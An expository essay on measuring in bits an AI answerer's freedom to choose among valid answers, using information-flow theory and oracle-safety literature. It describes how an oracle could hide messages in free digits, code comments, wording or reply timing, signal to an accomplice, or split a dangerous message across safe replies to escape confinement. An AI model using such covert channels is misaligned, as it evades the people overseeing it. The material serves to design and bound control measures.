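# Counting an AI answerer's freedom in bits when valid answers are infinite or equivalent

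## What the bit count measures and where it fails

An AI system often has several correct answers to a question. If a user asks for a prime factor of 30, the system can reply 2, 3 or 5. AI safety researchers care about this choice because a capable system might use it to steer whoever reads the reply, without ever answering falsely. The simplest way to measure the choice in bits is to count the correct answers and take the base-2 logarithm. This works well for short lists, but it fails when the correct answers form an infinite set or when many of them are different ways of putting the same thing.

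Writers on AI safety usually call a system that only answers questions an oracle. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes oracles as systems that might answer at a superintelligent level but do not pursue goals of their own. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), oracles appeal partly because they can influence the world only through their users. That restriction may be weaker than it looks, because a question-answering system can still issue a self-fulfilling prophecy, as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out.

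An answerer is any AI system that chooses which answer to give, whether or not it has goals. A checker is whatever accepts or rejects an answer. It could be a few lines of code that divide one number by another, a program that verifies proofs, or a person with an answer key. The valid set is all the answers to a question that the checker accepts.

A check can show that an answer is correct, but not why the answerer chose it over another. Christiano's 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes the general worry that an answer can pass every automatic test and still carry content that a hostile system put there to gain influence. He later marked the scheme proposed in the post as not working.

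Freedom to choose among valid answers can be dangerous even when the answers carry no hidden content. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Suppose that 10%, 80% and 90% would each become the true probability if announced, though 80% only precariously. A checker that tests whether the announced figure comes true must accept all three. Heitzig calls the rule the system uses to choose among them "discretion", and worries that a capable system could bend it towards outcomes it likes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that several equally correct answers would give an AI "degrees of freedom" to influence the world.

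Some designs try to eliminate the answerer's choice. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) separates the system that makes predictions from the code that decides what to release, and puts selection in that code, under explicit and audited criteria. Counting bits is useful when the answerer still has some choice and someone needs to know how much.

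### A question with five right answers

Take the request "name a prime factor of 2,310". Since 2,310 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11, the valid set has five members. The answerer's discretion, meaning its freedom to choose within the valid set, is the base-two logarithm of that number:

log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

One bit is a choice between two options, and each doubling of the valid set adds one bit. A set with one member gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The engineer Ralph Hartley proposed the logarithmic measure, and Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) built a general theory on it. Shannon chose the logarithm partly for convenience, because it grows in proportion to the equipment. A two-position switch stores one bit, and N such switches have 2ᴺ possible states and store N bits.

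Small changes to the question can change the bit count a lot. "Name the smallest prime factor of 2,310" has one valid answer and leaves no discretion. "List all the prime factors of 2,310" has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 valid answers, or 6.91 bits, if the checker accepts the factors in any order, though the lists differ only in their ordering. If the answerer may also decline to answer, the original question has six possible replies instead of five, or 2.58 bits.

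### Where counting breaks down

Suppose the question is "give a real number whose square lies within 0.01 of 2". Every number from about 1.4107 to 1.4177 passes, and so do the corresponding negative numbers. There are infinitely many valid answers, so the logarithm of their number has no finite value. This is also a practical problem, because any decimal that begins 1.414 passes and the answerer can choose the later digits freely. Each free digit has ten possible values, so it carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Unless someone rounds the reply, a thousand free digits carry more than 3,300 bits, enough to encode a paragraph of English.

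*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contains a less artificial case. A conditional probability is the probability that two events both happen, divided by the probability of the event that is assumed. If the assumed event has probability zero, the ratio is zero over zero. Any prediction then satisfies the training objective, so every number between 0 and 1 is a valid answer.

The bit count fails for programs in a related way. Suppose a user requests a program, of any length, that doubles its input. One valid program multiplies the input by two, another adds the input to itself, and a third does the same but then adds seven and subtracts it again. The answerer can also insert comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, a comment of n symbols can take 32ⁿ forms and adds 5n bits, and the request doesn't limit n. Each program is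 finite, but there is no longest one, so the set of valid programs is infinite until someone caps the length.

In ordinary language, even a finite count can mislead. Consider the answer "The bridge will probably close on Monday because of the storm." The answerer could write "is likely to" for "will probably", "shut" for "close" and "owing to" for "because of", or move "on Monday" to the front. These four independent alternatives give 2⁴ = 16 sentences, or 4 bits. But a driver asking about the bridge would say the answerer had no choice, since all 16 sentences report the same thing.

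The 4 bits may still matter, though. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) raises the possibility that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing an answer will choose wording that makes the answer a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whether two wordings count as the same answer therefore depends on what effects the difference between them could have.

Counting meanings instead of texts requires an equivalence relation, a rule for which answers count as the same. The rule must meet three conditions. Every answer is equivalent to itself. If A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A. If A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C. Informal ideas of similarity tend to break the last condition. For example, if two numbers count as equivalent when they differ by less than 0.001, then 1.4140 is equivalent to 1.4148 and 1.4148 is equivalent to 1.4156, but 1.4140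 is not equivalent to 1.4156.

An equivalence relation divides the valid answers into classes of equivalent answers, with each answer in exactly one class. This division is called a partition, and a finer partition has more classes. The bit count is then the logarithm of the number of classes.

The count depends heavily on the partition. If all sixteen bridge sentences form one class, the count is 0 bits. If the partition separates the sentences that open with "On Monday" from the rest, there are two classes and the count is 1 bit. If every sentence has its own class, the count is again 4 bits. The sentences don't change between these cases, so a bit count for free text means little unless whoever reports it also states the equivalence relation.

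### Capacity and surprisal

Capacity is the base-two logarithm of the number of valid answers that the recipient can tell apart. It limits how many bits a choice among those answers can convey, whatever the answerer's purpose or code.

The prime-factor question has a capacity of 2.32 bits, the same as its discretion, because the recipient can tell all five answers apart. Suppose the answerer has learned a random 128-bit password and wants to pass it to an accomplice who sees only the reply. Five replies can single out at most five of the 2¹²⁸ possible passwords, so the accomplice's best guess succeeds with a probability of at most 5/2¹²⁸, which is negligible. This limit holds only if the accomplice receives no signal other than the reply itself. If the accomplice can also observe whether the reply came in the first minute or the second, there are ten distinguishable signals, and the capacity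 rises by one bit.

Capacity is a maximum, and actual use may fall well short of it. Shannon illustrates this with a teletype that has 32 symbols. Each symbol represents five bits, so a machine that sends n symbols per second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. Whether it reaches that rate depends on the source that feeds it.

Surprisal, by contrast, belongs to a single answer. It is minus the base-two logarithm of the probability that a reference distribution gives to that answer, where a reference distribution is a probability distribution over answers that someone fixes independently of the answerer. Suppose the reference distribution for the prime-factor question favours small primes:

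| Answer | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 5 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 7 | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| 11 | 1/16 | 4 bits |

The reply 11 has a surprisal of 4 bits, although the capacity is only 2.32 bits. Surprisal measures how unusual an answer is under the chosen distribution, and an unusual answer need not convey much information. An answerer that always replies 11 conveys nothing to someone who knows its habit, yet each reply has a surprisal of 4 bits under this distribution. Surprisal equals capacity for every answer only when the reference distribution makes all five answers equally likely, because each then has a surprisal of −log₂(1/5), or 2.32 bits. Shannon also requires messages to be equally likely when he uses their number as a measure of information.

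The distinction between capacity and surprisal matters most when the set of valid answers is infinite. Suppose someone numbers all the programs that double their input and gives the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The nth program then has a surprisal of exactly n bits, which is finite even though the capacity is infinite. But the surprisals have no upper bound, and numbering the programs differently would change them. Measures of how strongly an AI system optimises build on surprisal, so they also depend on the reference distribution.

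### Adding bits over several questions

The best-known attempt to make an oracle safe by limiting its choice of answers is Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its overriding goal is to escape confinement, and that at least one possible output would eventually get it released. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can reply only from a finite list L of answers that its designers have made sure could not lead to escape. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the size K of the smallest dangerous message and permitting only shorter messages. The safety of the design depends on this estimate, but they give no procedure for making it.

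Unlike a valid set, the list L can include wrong answers. In one example, L is a list of companies, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the coming week. The designers act on the answer without screening it first, then reward the oracle according to how well that company did. An oracle that preferred the consequences of a wrong answer to the reward could give the wrong answer. The logarithm of the length of L therefore measures everything the oracle could output, right or wrong, whereas discretion covers only answers that a checker accepts.

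Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider questions whose answers don't fit in one permitted message. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the last five. Each reply comes from a set L of 32 messages that the designers trust, but the pair is one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that they have no grounds for trusting. Each oracle could deliver half of a dangerous message. In the paper's notation, the safety of L does not imply the safety of L × L.

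Over several questions, the numbers of options multiply, so their logarithms add. Gatterbauer, in *Foundations and Applications of Information Theory*, illustrates this with a die that has four outcomes. One roll gives 2 bits, and three rolls have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 outcomes, which is 6 bits. Likewise, ten questions with five valid answers each give the answerer 23.2 bits in total. Splitting a question into smaller ones does not reduce the sum, since choosing among the 1,024 possible answers by yes-or-no replies takes ten replies, which is again 10 bits.

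Checking each piece before asking for the next helps. If the designers can verify the first five bits on their own, Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem, because the designers can run the first oracle, reward it, and shut it down before starting the second. The first half has only one valid version, so a checker that rejects all the others before anyone reads them leaves the answerer no discretion, even though the reply is 5 bits long. Checking after someone has read both halves is too late to narrow the choice. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that a low-bandwidth oracle should care only about the reward for its next output. An oracle that cared about a whole series of questions could spread a dangerous message across replies that are each safe individually.

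### Bits and harm

None of these figures measures how much damage an answer could do. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a bare "yes" or "no" would get an oracle released, which seems right, but release is only one kind of harm. Without the precarious 80% answer, Heitzig's start-up example has two valid answers. The answerer then has exactly one bit of discretion, and its choice determines whether the company has a 10% or a 90% chance of success. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for their design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. How bad this is depends on who acts on the answer and what they have at stake, neither of which can be inferred from the number of valid answers. Shannon deliberately left the meaning of messages out of his theory as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and a measure that uses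 his logarithm leaves it out too.

A large bit count can be just as uninformative as a small one. A thousand random digits after 1.414 amount to more than 3,300 bits, but they make no difference to a carpenter who cuts to the nearest millimetre. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason to separate the number of options from the danger. It studies AI agents that pursue a fixed but imperfectly specified goal, and states conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. For example, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid would struggle to get even one change accepted if it acted at random. If it were very capable and its goal rewarded a low number of outages, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. These results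 concern agents that act, and they rest on strong assumptions about the environment, so they apply to answerers only by analogy. The analogy suggests that the risk depends on how well a system can pick among its options as well as on how many it has.

The bit count bears on harm indirectly, because it determines how many answers a designer would have to inspect to rule harm out. At 5 bits there are 32 answers, and the designer can read all of them. At 10 bits there are 1,024, which is tedious but possible. At 40 bits there are about a trillion, so the designer needs an argument that covers many answers at once.

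## Which differences between answers should count

Before counting valid answers, a designer has to decide which of them to treat as different. The most useful test is whether the recipient receives anything different. An answer often changes on its way to the recipient, because software may round a number, cut a text short or replace a sentence with a stock phrase. A function can describe any such change. It assigns exactly one output to each valid answer, and two answers belong to the same answer class when they have the same output. If V is the valid set, f is the function and |f(V)| is the number of different outputs, then

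discretion = log₂ |f(V)|.

Suppose the answerer again chooses a prime factor of 2,310, but the recipient learns only whether it is even or odd. The function sends 2 to "even" and 3, 5, 7 and 11 to "odd". With two possible outputs, the answerer's discretion falls from 2.32 bits to 1 bit.

Rounding, truncation and merging by meaning all work this way. Truncating 1.4112, 1.4139 and 1.4163 to two decimal places gives 1.41 for all three, which is one output and 0 bits. Rounding them gives 1.41, 1.41 and 1.42, which is two outputs and 1 bit. Merging by meaning maps all sixteen bridge sentences to one statement about the closure. The relation "has the same output as" always meets the three conditions for an equivalence relation, so any function gives a proper partition. The rule that merged numbers less than 0.001 apart failed because it only compared answers in pairs, without assigning them outputs.

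This method comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that studies how much a program's output reveals about a secret input. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives the example of a program that copies the last five bits of a secret 32-bit number to a public output. This divides the possible secrets into 2⁵ = 32 classes of 2²⁷ numbers each, and an observer who sees the output learns only which class the secret belongs to. With an AI answerer, the chosen answer takes the place of the secret, and whatever stands between the answerer and the recipient takes the place of the program.

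### Why the number of outputs sets the limit

Information theorists call anything that carries a message from a sender to a recipient a channel. A channel is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. The central theorem is that a deterministic channel with n possible outputs has a capacity of exactly log₂ n bits. Phan (2015), in *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, gives a short proof, which relies on Shannon's entropy. Entropy is the average surprisal of the outputs. If the outputs have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, their entropy is

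H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … + pₙ log₂(1/pₙ).

The proof has three steps:

1. The information that an output carries about the answer is the entropy of the output, minus the entropy it would still have for someone who already knew the answer. In a deterministic channel, anyone who knows the answer also knows the output, so the second quantity is zero. The information therefore equals H.
2. H is largest when all n outputs are equally likely, which Phan shows with calculus. Each probability is then 1/n, and the sum is n × (1/n) × log₂ n = log₂ n.
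3. The answerer can reach this maximum. It picks one answer from each class and gives each of them with probability 1/n.

Reaching the maximum can require giving some answers more often than others. If an answerer gives the five prime factors equally often, the recipient sees "even" a fifth of the time, and the entropy is only 0.72 bits. To convey a full bit, the answerer has to reply "2" half of the time.

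Because entropy is an average, it can hide a serious leak. Smith compares two programs that process a random secret, say 64 bits long. The first reveals the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the last nine bits. By entropy, the first leaks about 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9, so the first looks slightly safer. But the first gives away the whole secret one time in eight, while an observer of the second has only one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing it. Counting outputs correctly ranks the second as safer against this threat, since it has 512 outputs and the first has 2⁶¹ + 1.

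The count also limits how much a reply can improve a single guess. Suppose an accomplice wants to guess a secret that the answerer knows, and its best guess would succeed with probability p if it saw no reply. Each possible secret has a probability of at most p, so the probability that a particular output appears and the accomplice then guesses correctly is also at most p. Adding this up over n possible outputs gives at most np, so the reply can multiply the chance of success by at most n. The earlier limit of 5/2¹²⁸ for the random password came from this calculation.

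The argument does not require any particular relation between the secret and the answer. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) derives an exact formula for the most that an output can reveal about any secret connected to the sender's choice. For a deterministic channel, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of outputs that actually occur.

### A password check with two very different figures

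The gap between capacity and actual use can be enormous. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, consider a program that compares a guess with a 64-bit password and reports whether they match. For any fixed guess there are two classes of passwords. One contains only the password that matches, and the other contains the remaining 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the password is uniformly random, the entropy of the program's output is

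2⁻⁶⁴ × 64 + (1 − 2⁻⁶⁴) × log₂(1/(1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)) ≈ 3.55 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits.

Heusser and Malacaria give 3.47 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is only the first term. Either way, a single failed guess reveals almost nothing. Yet the program's capacity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, because its output would have an entropy of 1 bit if a match and a mismatch were equally likely.

For passwords the tiny figure is often the relevant one, since people don't choose passwords to match a stranger's guess. An answerer, though, might choose its answer to match what the recipient checks for. Suppose a question has 2⁶⁴ valid answers and the recipient's software checks only whether the reply is one particular answer. An answerer that picks at random conveys practically nothing, but one that is trying to send a signal can give that particular answer half the time and convey a full bit. A designer who doesn't know which kind of answerer is replying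 should use the capacity, here one bit.

Capacity has its own weakness when someone applies several tests to the same secret, because the capacities of the individual tests don't determine how much they reveal together. As Smith points out, k password guesses can separate the possible passwords into at most k + 1 classes, because each failed guess eliminates only one password. If the program instead reports whether the secret is larger than the guess, k well-chosen guesses can produce 2ᵏ classes. Ten password guesses therefore give at most 11 classes, or 3.46 bits, while ten well-chosen comparisons can give 1,024 classes, or 10 bits, even though each test has a capacity of 1 bit in both cases. Adding the capacities of separate tests gives a valid upper limit, but finding the exact figure requires counting the classes that all the tests produce together.

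### Finer and coarser partitions

One partition refines another if each of its classes lies entirely inside one class of the other. Truncating to three decimal places refines truncating to two, but rounding to three places does not refine rounding to two, even though it has more classes. For example, 1.4147 and 1.4153 both round to 1.415, but to two places they round to 1.41 and 1.42.

Refinement explains why further processing never adds bits. Suppose one program truncates a reply and a second program then works on the result. If the first gives two answers the same output, the second receives the same input for both and can't separate them. It can merge classes but not split them, so the number of classes stays the same or falls. This holds only if the second program works from the truncated reply alone, because a program that also had access to the original answer could restore differences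 that the truncation had removed. And if the second step is a translation done by another AI system, that system's choice of words adds discretion that the original count didn't cover.

Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010) prove in *Quantitative Information Flow* that one program's partition refines another's exactly when the first program reveals at least as much as the second under every probability distribution over the secrets. The result holds whether the measure is entropy, the chance of guessing the secret in one try or the average number of guesses needed. A finer partition also has at least as large a capacity, but a program with a larger capacity need not have a finer partition.

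A small example from Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, shows why. One partition groups four answers as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another groups them as {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both have two classes and a capacity of 1 bit, but neither refines the other. If the answerer only ever chooses between 1 and 3, only the first partition separates the two answers. If it chooses between 1 and 2, only the second does. An observer who sees both outputs can identify all four answers, which makes 2 bits. So a designer who replaces one filter with another of equal capacity can't assume that the new one blocks everything the old one did.

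### Merging on paper and merging in practice

A partition describes what the recipient receives only if something removes the differences within each class. Consider again the request for a real number whose square lies within 0.01 of 2. If the designers round the valid answers to two decimal places for counting, they find four classes (1.41, 1.42 and their negatives) and report 2 bits. But if the software then delivers the answerer's original text, a thousand free digits still reach the recipient, and the true figure is more than 3,300 bits. The same error occurs if a designer counts the sixteen bridge sentences as one class but delivers whichever sentence the answerer wrote.

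The remedy is enforced merging, in which software replaces each answer with the standard form of its class before anyone or anything else receives it. Each class has one standard form, a member that stands for the whole class, so four classes produce only four possible replies and the count of 2 bits is correct.

A standard form should itself be a valid answer. The obvious choices here, 1.41 and 1.42, both fail because their squares, 1.9881 and 2.0164, miss the target by more than 0.01. The designers could instead use 1.412 and 1.416, which fall in the same two classes and pass the check. Running the checker on each standard form would catch such mistakes.

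Delivering a random member of the class also works. A program could toss four coins, one for each pair of alternatives in the bridge sentence, and send whichever of the sixteen sentences results. Because the coins choose the sentence, it carries no information about which wording the answerer originally used. The coin tosses must not depend on that wording. If the program derived its random numbers from the original text, the answerer could search for a wording that produced the sentence it wanted. If the answerer were allowed to see the result and submit again, it could also keep resubmitting until that sentence came up. A standard form, where one exists, is easier to audit because the designers can read every text that the system might send.

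Some systems for AI agents already enforce merging by restricting the format of a reply. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Fides, a system for agents that read untrusted material, such as emails that may contain hidden instructions. Fides can keep this material away from the main language model and have a separate, isolated model answer questions about it. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing text outside a given format, can force the isolated model to answer only true or false. The paper orders formats by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false replies through fixed lists of options to free text, which has no limit. A true-or-false reply limits the influence of the untrusted material to 1 bit, so a security policy may let the agent take important actions based on such a reply even though it would block free text from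 the same source. The limit applies to each reply separately, so twenty true-or-false replies about an email can let in up to 20 bits.

All these methods have a drawback when the differences they discard are useful. An isolated model that can output only true or false can't summarise an email. An engineer who needs six decimal places can't work with 1.412. If the standard form of a program omits comments, the answerer can't hide anything in them, but the people who maintain the program lose the explanations.

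### What happens when a merge is wrong

If a designer counts answers with different effects as one answer but still delivers the answerer's original wording, the count is too low. Suppose the checker accepts both "The bridge will probably close on Monday" and "The bridge may close on Monday". The designer puts them in one class because both warn of a closure, and reports 0 bits. Some drivers would take another route after reading "probably" but not after reading "may". The answerer can influence their decision through its choice of word, so the count omits 1 bit of discretion.

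Leaving duplicates apart makes the count too high, as with the 4 bits for the sixteen bridge sentences.

For safety purposes it is better to overstate discretion, because a count that is too high is still an upper bound. A cautious designer therefore merges answers only after proving them equivalent. Suppose the designer can prove that twelve of the sixteen bridge sentences are equivalent but isn't sure about the other four. The partition then has five classes, one for the twelve and one for each of the others, and the count is 2.32 bits. If all sixteen turn out to be equivalent, the true figure is 0 bits and the bound still holds. In general, a partition built only from proven equivalences refines the true partition, so it can't have fewer classes. If a partition wrongly merges some answers and wrongly separates others, its count may be too high or too low.

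A proof that two answers are equivalent has to cover everything that matters to the recipient. Two programs that always compute the same result may still differ in speed or in comments that a person will read, so they are equivalent only for someone who needs nothing but the results. Proving that two programs always compute the same result can also be very hard, so a cautious count for programs may be much too high.

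Enforced merging changes the harm done by wrongly treating two answers as equivalent. Suppose the software sends "The bridge may close on Monday" whichever of the two warnings the answerer wrote. Only one text can arrive, so the count of 0 bits is correct even though the warnings mean different things. The mistake now directly harms the driver, who may get a weaker warning than the evidence justified. The designer gets a reliable bound but a less accurate answer, which may or may not be worth it.

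### Different recipients, different counts

An answerer can have different amounts of discretion towards different recipients of the same reply. Suppose a city asks an AI system to choose a day for bridge repairs, and the checker accepts any of four days. The reply has one field for the day and a separate note to residents, which apologises for the inconvenience without naming the day. The answerer can phrase the note in eight ways.

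| Recipient | What it receives | Classes | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling program | The day | 4 | 2 bits |
| Resident | The note | 8 | 3 bits |
| City archivist | The day and the note | 32 | 5 bits |

Neither the scheduling program's partition nor the resident's refines the other, because each separates some replies that the other groups together. The archivist's partition refines both. If the note does name the day, the resident can distinguish all 32 replies, and the resident's figure rises to 5 bits. The archivist's figure stays at 5 bits because the field repeats information already in the note. Adding the program's 2 bits to the resident's 5 would give 7, which counts the day twice.

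A limit that must hold for everyone has to use the partition of a recipient who sees everything that leaves the system. Recipients include people who read the logs later, and two recipients who can compare what they received count as one who sees both parts. For human readers, it is safest to count every difference in the delivered text, because relying on what a person would notice is risky. Most residents would ignore whether the note says "sorry" or "we apologise", but an accomplice with an agreed code would look for the difference.

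Some recipients choose what they see, for example by asking a follow-up question. Mestel proves that the capacity of a deterministic system is then the logarithm of the largest number of outputs the recipient could see under any one strategy. If a visitor to the city's website can open either the day field or the note, but not both, the capacity is 3 bits, the larger of the two figures. Mestel also shows that, for deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states, capacity grows either logarithmically or linearly with the length of the interaction, and interprets logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. In the guessing examples above, k password guesses reveal at most log₂(k + 1) bits, which is logarithmic growth, while k comparisons can reveal k bits, which is linear growth, until the whole secret is known.

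### Refusals and delays

A refusal counts as an output, as it did for the prime-factor question. An error message shown when the checker rejects a reply also counts, because the answerer could trigger it by deliberately submitting a wrong answer. The error message raises the count for the prime-factor question from six outputs to seven, or 2.81 bits, unless the software shows the same text for a refusal and an error.

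Privacy researchers know this problem from databases that refuse to answer sensitive questions. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, warns that a refusal can itself reveal sensitive data. Suppose a database has disclosed that three people's salaries add up to 15 units, and someone then asks for the highest of the three. If the database refuses only when the true answer would reveal someone's salary, a refusal reveals that all three people earn 5, because a highest salary above 5 would leave open who earns what. The slides recommend simulatable auditing, in which the decision to refuse depends only on what the person asking already knows. Designers of AI systems can do something similar by using a fixed rule that decides whether to refuse based on the question alone. A refusal then adds nothing to the answerer's discretion, because the answerer doesn't choose whether to refuse.

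Reply times need the same treatment. If the recipient can distinguish four reply times, the six outputs of the prime-factor question become 24 combinations, or 4.58 bits. Designers can easily overlook timing. The formal guarantee for confidential data in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* excludes timing, the length of network packets and the order in which an agent uses its tools.

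*A Provably Secure And Efficient Countermeasure Against Timing Attacks* (Köpf and Dürmuth, 2009) studies how much an attacker can learn about a cryptographic key by timing a system as it processes messages the attacker doesn't know. It proves that n measurements, each with |O| possible results, reveal at most |O| log₂(n + 1) bits. With five possible times and 1,000 measurements, the limit is about 50 bits. This bound would be unsafe for an answerer that deliberately chooses its delays, because it can encode information in their order. There are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of delays, enough to carry about 2,322 bits.

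Köpf and Dürmuth use their bound to design a countermeasure that trades security against speed, and an answerer's designers face the same trade-off. Rounding the times in a log doesn't help against a recipient who has a clock, so the software has to delay the replies themselves. If it releases every reply one minute after the question, timing adds 0 bits, but users always wait a minute. The software also needs a rule for answers that aren't ready by then. If it sends the usual refusal message at one minute and discards the late answer, the answerer can't produce any new output by being slow.

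## Real-valued answers: rounding, tolerance and dimension

Rounding makes the number of valid real-valued answers finite, but that number depends on how coarsely the software rounds. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to design a steel beam welded from three plates. The checker accepts any design in which each plate is at least 10 mm and less than 20 mm thick.

The resolution, written δ, is the width of the cells that the rounding uses. Suppose the software cuts each thickness down to a multiple of 0.1 mm, so that everything from 14.3 up to 14.4 arrives as 14.3. The interval is L = 10 mm wide and contains 10/0.1 = 100 cells, so one thickness carries log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. In general, when the cells fit the interval exactly,

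bits per quantity = log₂(L/δ).

The answerer chooses the three thicknesses independently, so there are 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 possible designs, or 3 × 6.64 = 19.9 bits. For d independent quantities, each with width L and resolution δ, the total is d × log₂(L/δ) bits. Halving δ adds one bit per quantity, and since δ can always be halved again, the number of bits has no upper limit.

| Resolution | Values per thickness | Bits per thickness | Bits for the beam |
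|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 10 | 3.32 | 9.97 |
| 0.1 mm | 100 | 6.64 | 19.9 |
| 0.01 mm | 1,000 | 9.97 | 29.9 |
| Double precision | 2⁵² | 52 | 156 |

The last row shows the result when a designer leaves the rounding to the computer. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format for real numbers, divides each range between neighbouring powers of two into 2⁵² equal steps. The steps are 8/2⁵² = 2⁻⁴⁹ wide from 8 up to 16, and 2⁻⁴⁸ wide from 16 up to 32. The interval from 10 up to 16 contains 6 × 2⁴⁹ numbers, and the interval from 16 up to 20 contains 4 × 2⁴⁸ = 2 × 2⁴⁹. Together they contain 8 × 2⁴⁹ = 2⁵² numbers, which is exactly 52 bits per thickness.

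A step of 2⁻⁴⁹ mm is far smaller than an atom, so nearly all of these bits are useless to the engineer, but they are enough to carry a 128-bit password. Even the 156-bit limit holds only if the software passes on the double-precision numbers and not the answerer's own text.

### Why differential entropy is not a count

An answerer may favour some thicknesses over others. A probability density f describes such a habit: the probability that the thickness falls in a narrow cell of width δ around x is about f(x) × δ. Shannon defined the entropy of a density by replacing the sum in his formula with an integral:

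h = −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx.

Information theorists now call h the differential entropy. It seems to measure a real-valued answer without any choice of resolution, but it does not count anything by itself. To see what is missing, round the answer into cells of width δ and write out the ordinary entropy:

H ≈ −Σ f(xᵢ)δ × log₂(f(xᵢ)δ) = −Σ f(xᵢ)δ × log₂ f(xᵢ) − log₂ δ × Σ f(xᵢ)δ.

The first sum on the right approximates the integral h. The probabilities in the last sum add up to 1. So for small cells and a reasonably smooth density,

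H ≈ h − log₂ δ.

If the answerer favours no thickness, f(x) = 1/10 across the interval and h = log₂ 10 = 3.32. At 0.1 mm, −log₂ δ is also 3.32, and the sum is the 6.64 bits from before. Shannon shows that h is at most log₂ L for any density confined to an interval of width L, so favouring some thicknesses can only lower the figure. For example, if the thicknesses are normally distributed around 15 mm with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, then h = log₂(0.5 × √(2πe)) = 1.05, and the rounded thickness has an entropy of about 4.37 bits. A designer who needs a limit should still use the capacity, 6.64 bits.

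The problem with h alone is that it depends on the units. For the uniform density, h is 3.32 in millimetres, 0 in centimetres and −6.64 in metres, though the beam is the same. A choice also cannot carry a negative number of bits. Adding −log₂ δ fixes this as long as δ is in the same units. In metres, δ is 0.0001 and −log₂ δ is 13.29, which brings the total back to 6.64. Shannon explains that the scale of measurement sets an arbitrary zero at a uniform density over one unit of volume, and that any more concentrated density has negative entropy.

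A nonlinear change of scale is harder to handle than a change of units. A plate's bending stiffness depends on the cube of its thickness, so equal steps in stiffness are unequal steps in thickness, and rounding each quantity to the same number of decimals gives different counts of possible answers. The designer has to specify which quantity the software rounds or supply a reference density, which a later section explains.

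### How an equality constraint slows the growth

Rounding ten times more finely adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for each free quantity. Alfréd Rényi used this growth to define a dimension, first in a 1956 paper with János Balatoni and then, with stronger results, in *On the dimension and entropy of probability distributions* (1959). The method, as Csiszár summarises it in *Stochastics*, is to round a random quantity down to a multiple of 1/n and divide the entropy of the result by log₂ n. The limit of this ratio as n grows, if it exists, is the information dimension.

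If rounding to whole numbers leaves a finite entropy, a quantity with a density has dimension 1, and one that takes only discrete values has dimension 0. If d quantities have a joint density, their dimension is d. Subtracting d × log₂ n from the entropy, instead of dividing by log₂ n, gives h in the limit. This is the earlier formula with δ = 1/n. It shows that h measures information only up to a constant, d × log₂ n, which grows without limit as n does.

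Suppose the three thicknesses must add up to exactly 45 mm. The answerer can then choose only two of them freely, because the third must be 45 mm minus their sum. The table shows how many bits remain if the software permits only multiples of the resolution and the checker then tests the total.

| Requirement | At 0.1 mm | At 0.01 mm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.93 bits | 29.90 bits | 9.97 bits |
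| Total at least 45 mm | 18.91 bits | 28.90 bits | 9.99 bits |
| Total exactly 45 mm | 12.87 bits | 19.52 bits | 6.64 bits |

The inequality rules out about half of the designs, which removes about one bit at either resolution. The growth rate stays close to 3 × 3.32 bits per extra decimal place, so the dimension is still 3. The equality leaves only two dimensions, which cuts the growth to 2 × 3.32 bits per decimal place, so it removes more bits as the resolution gets finer. Adding one exact requirement can therefore reduce an answerer's discretion more than adding several loose ones.

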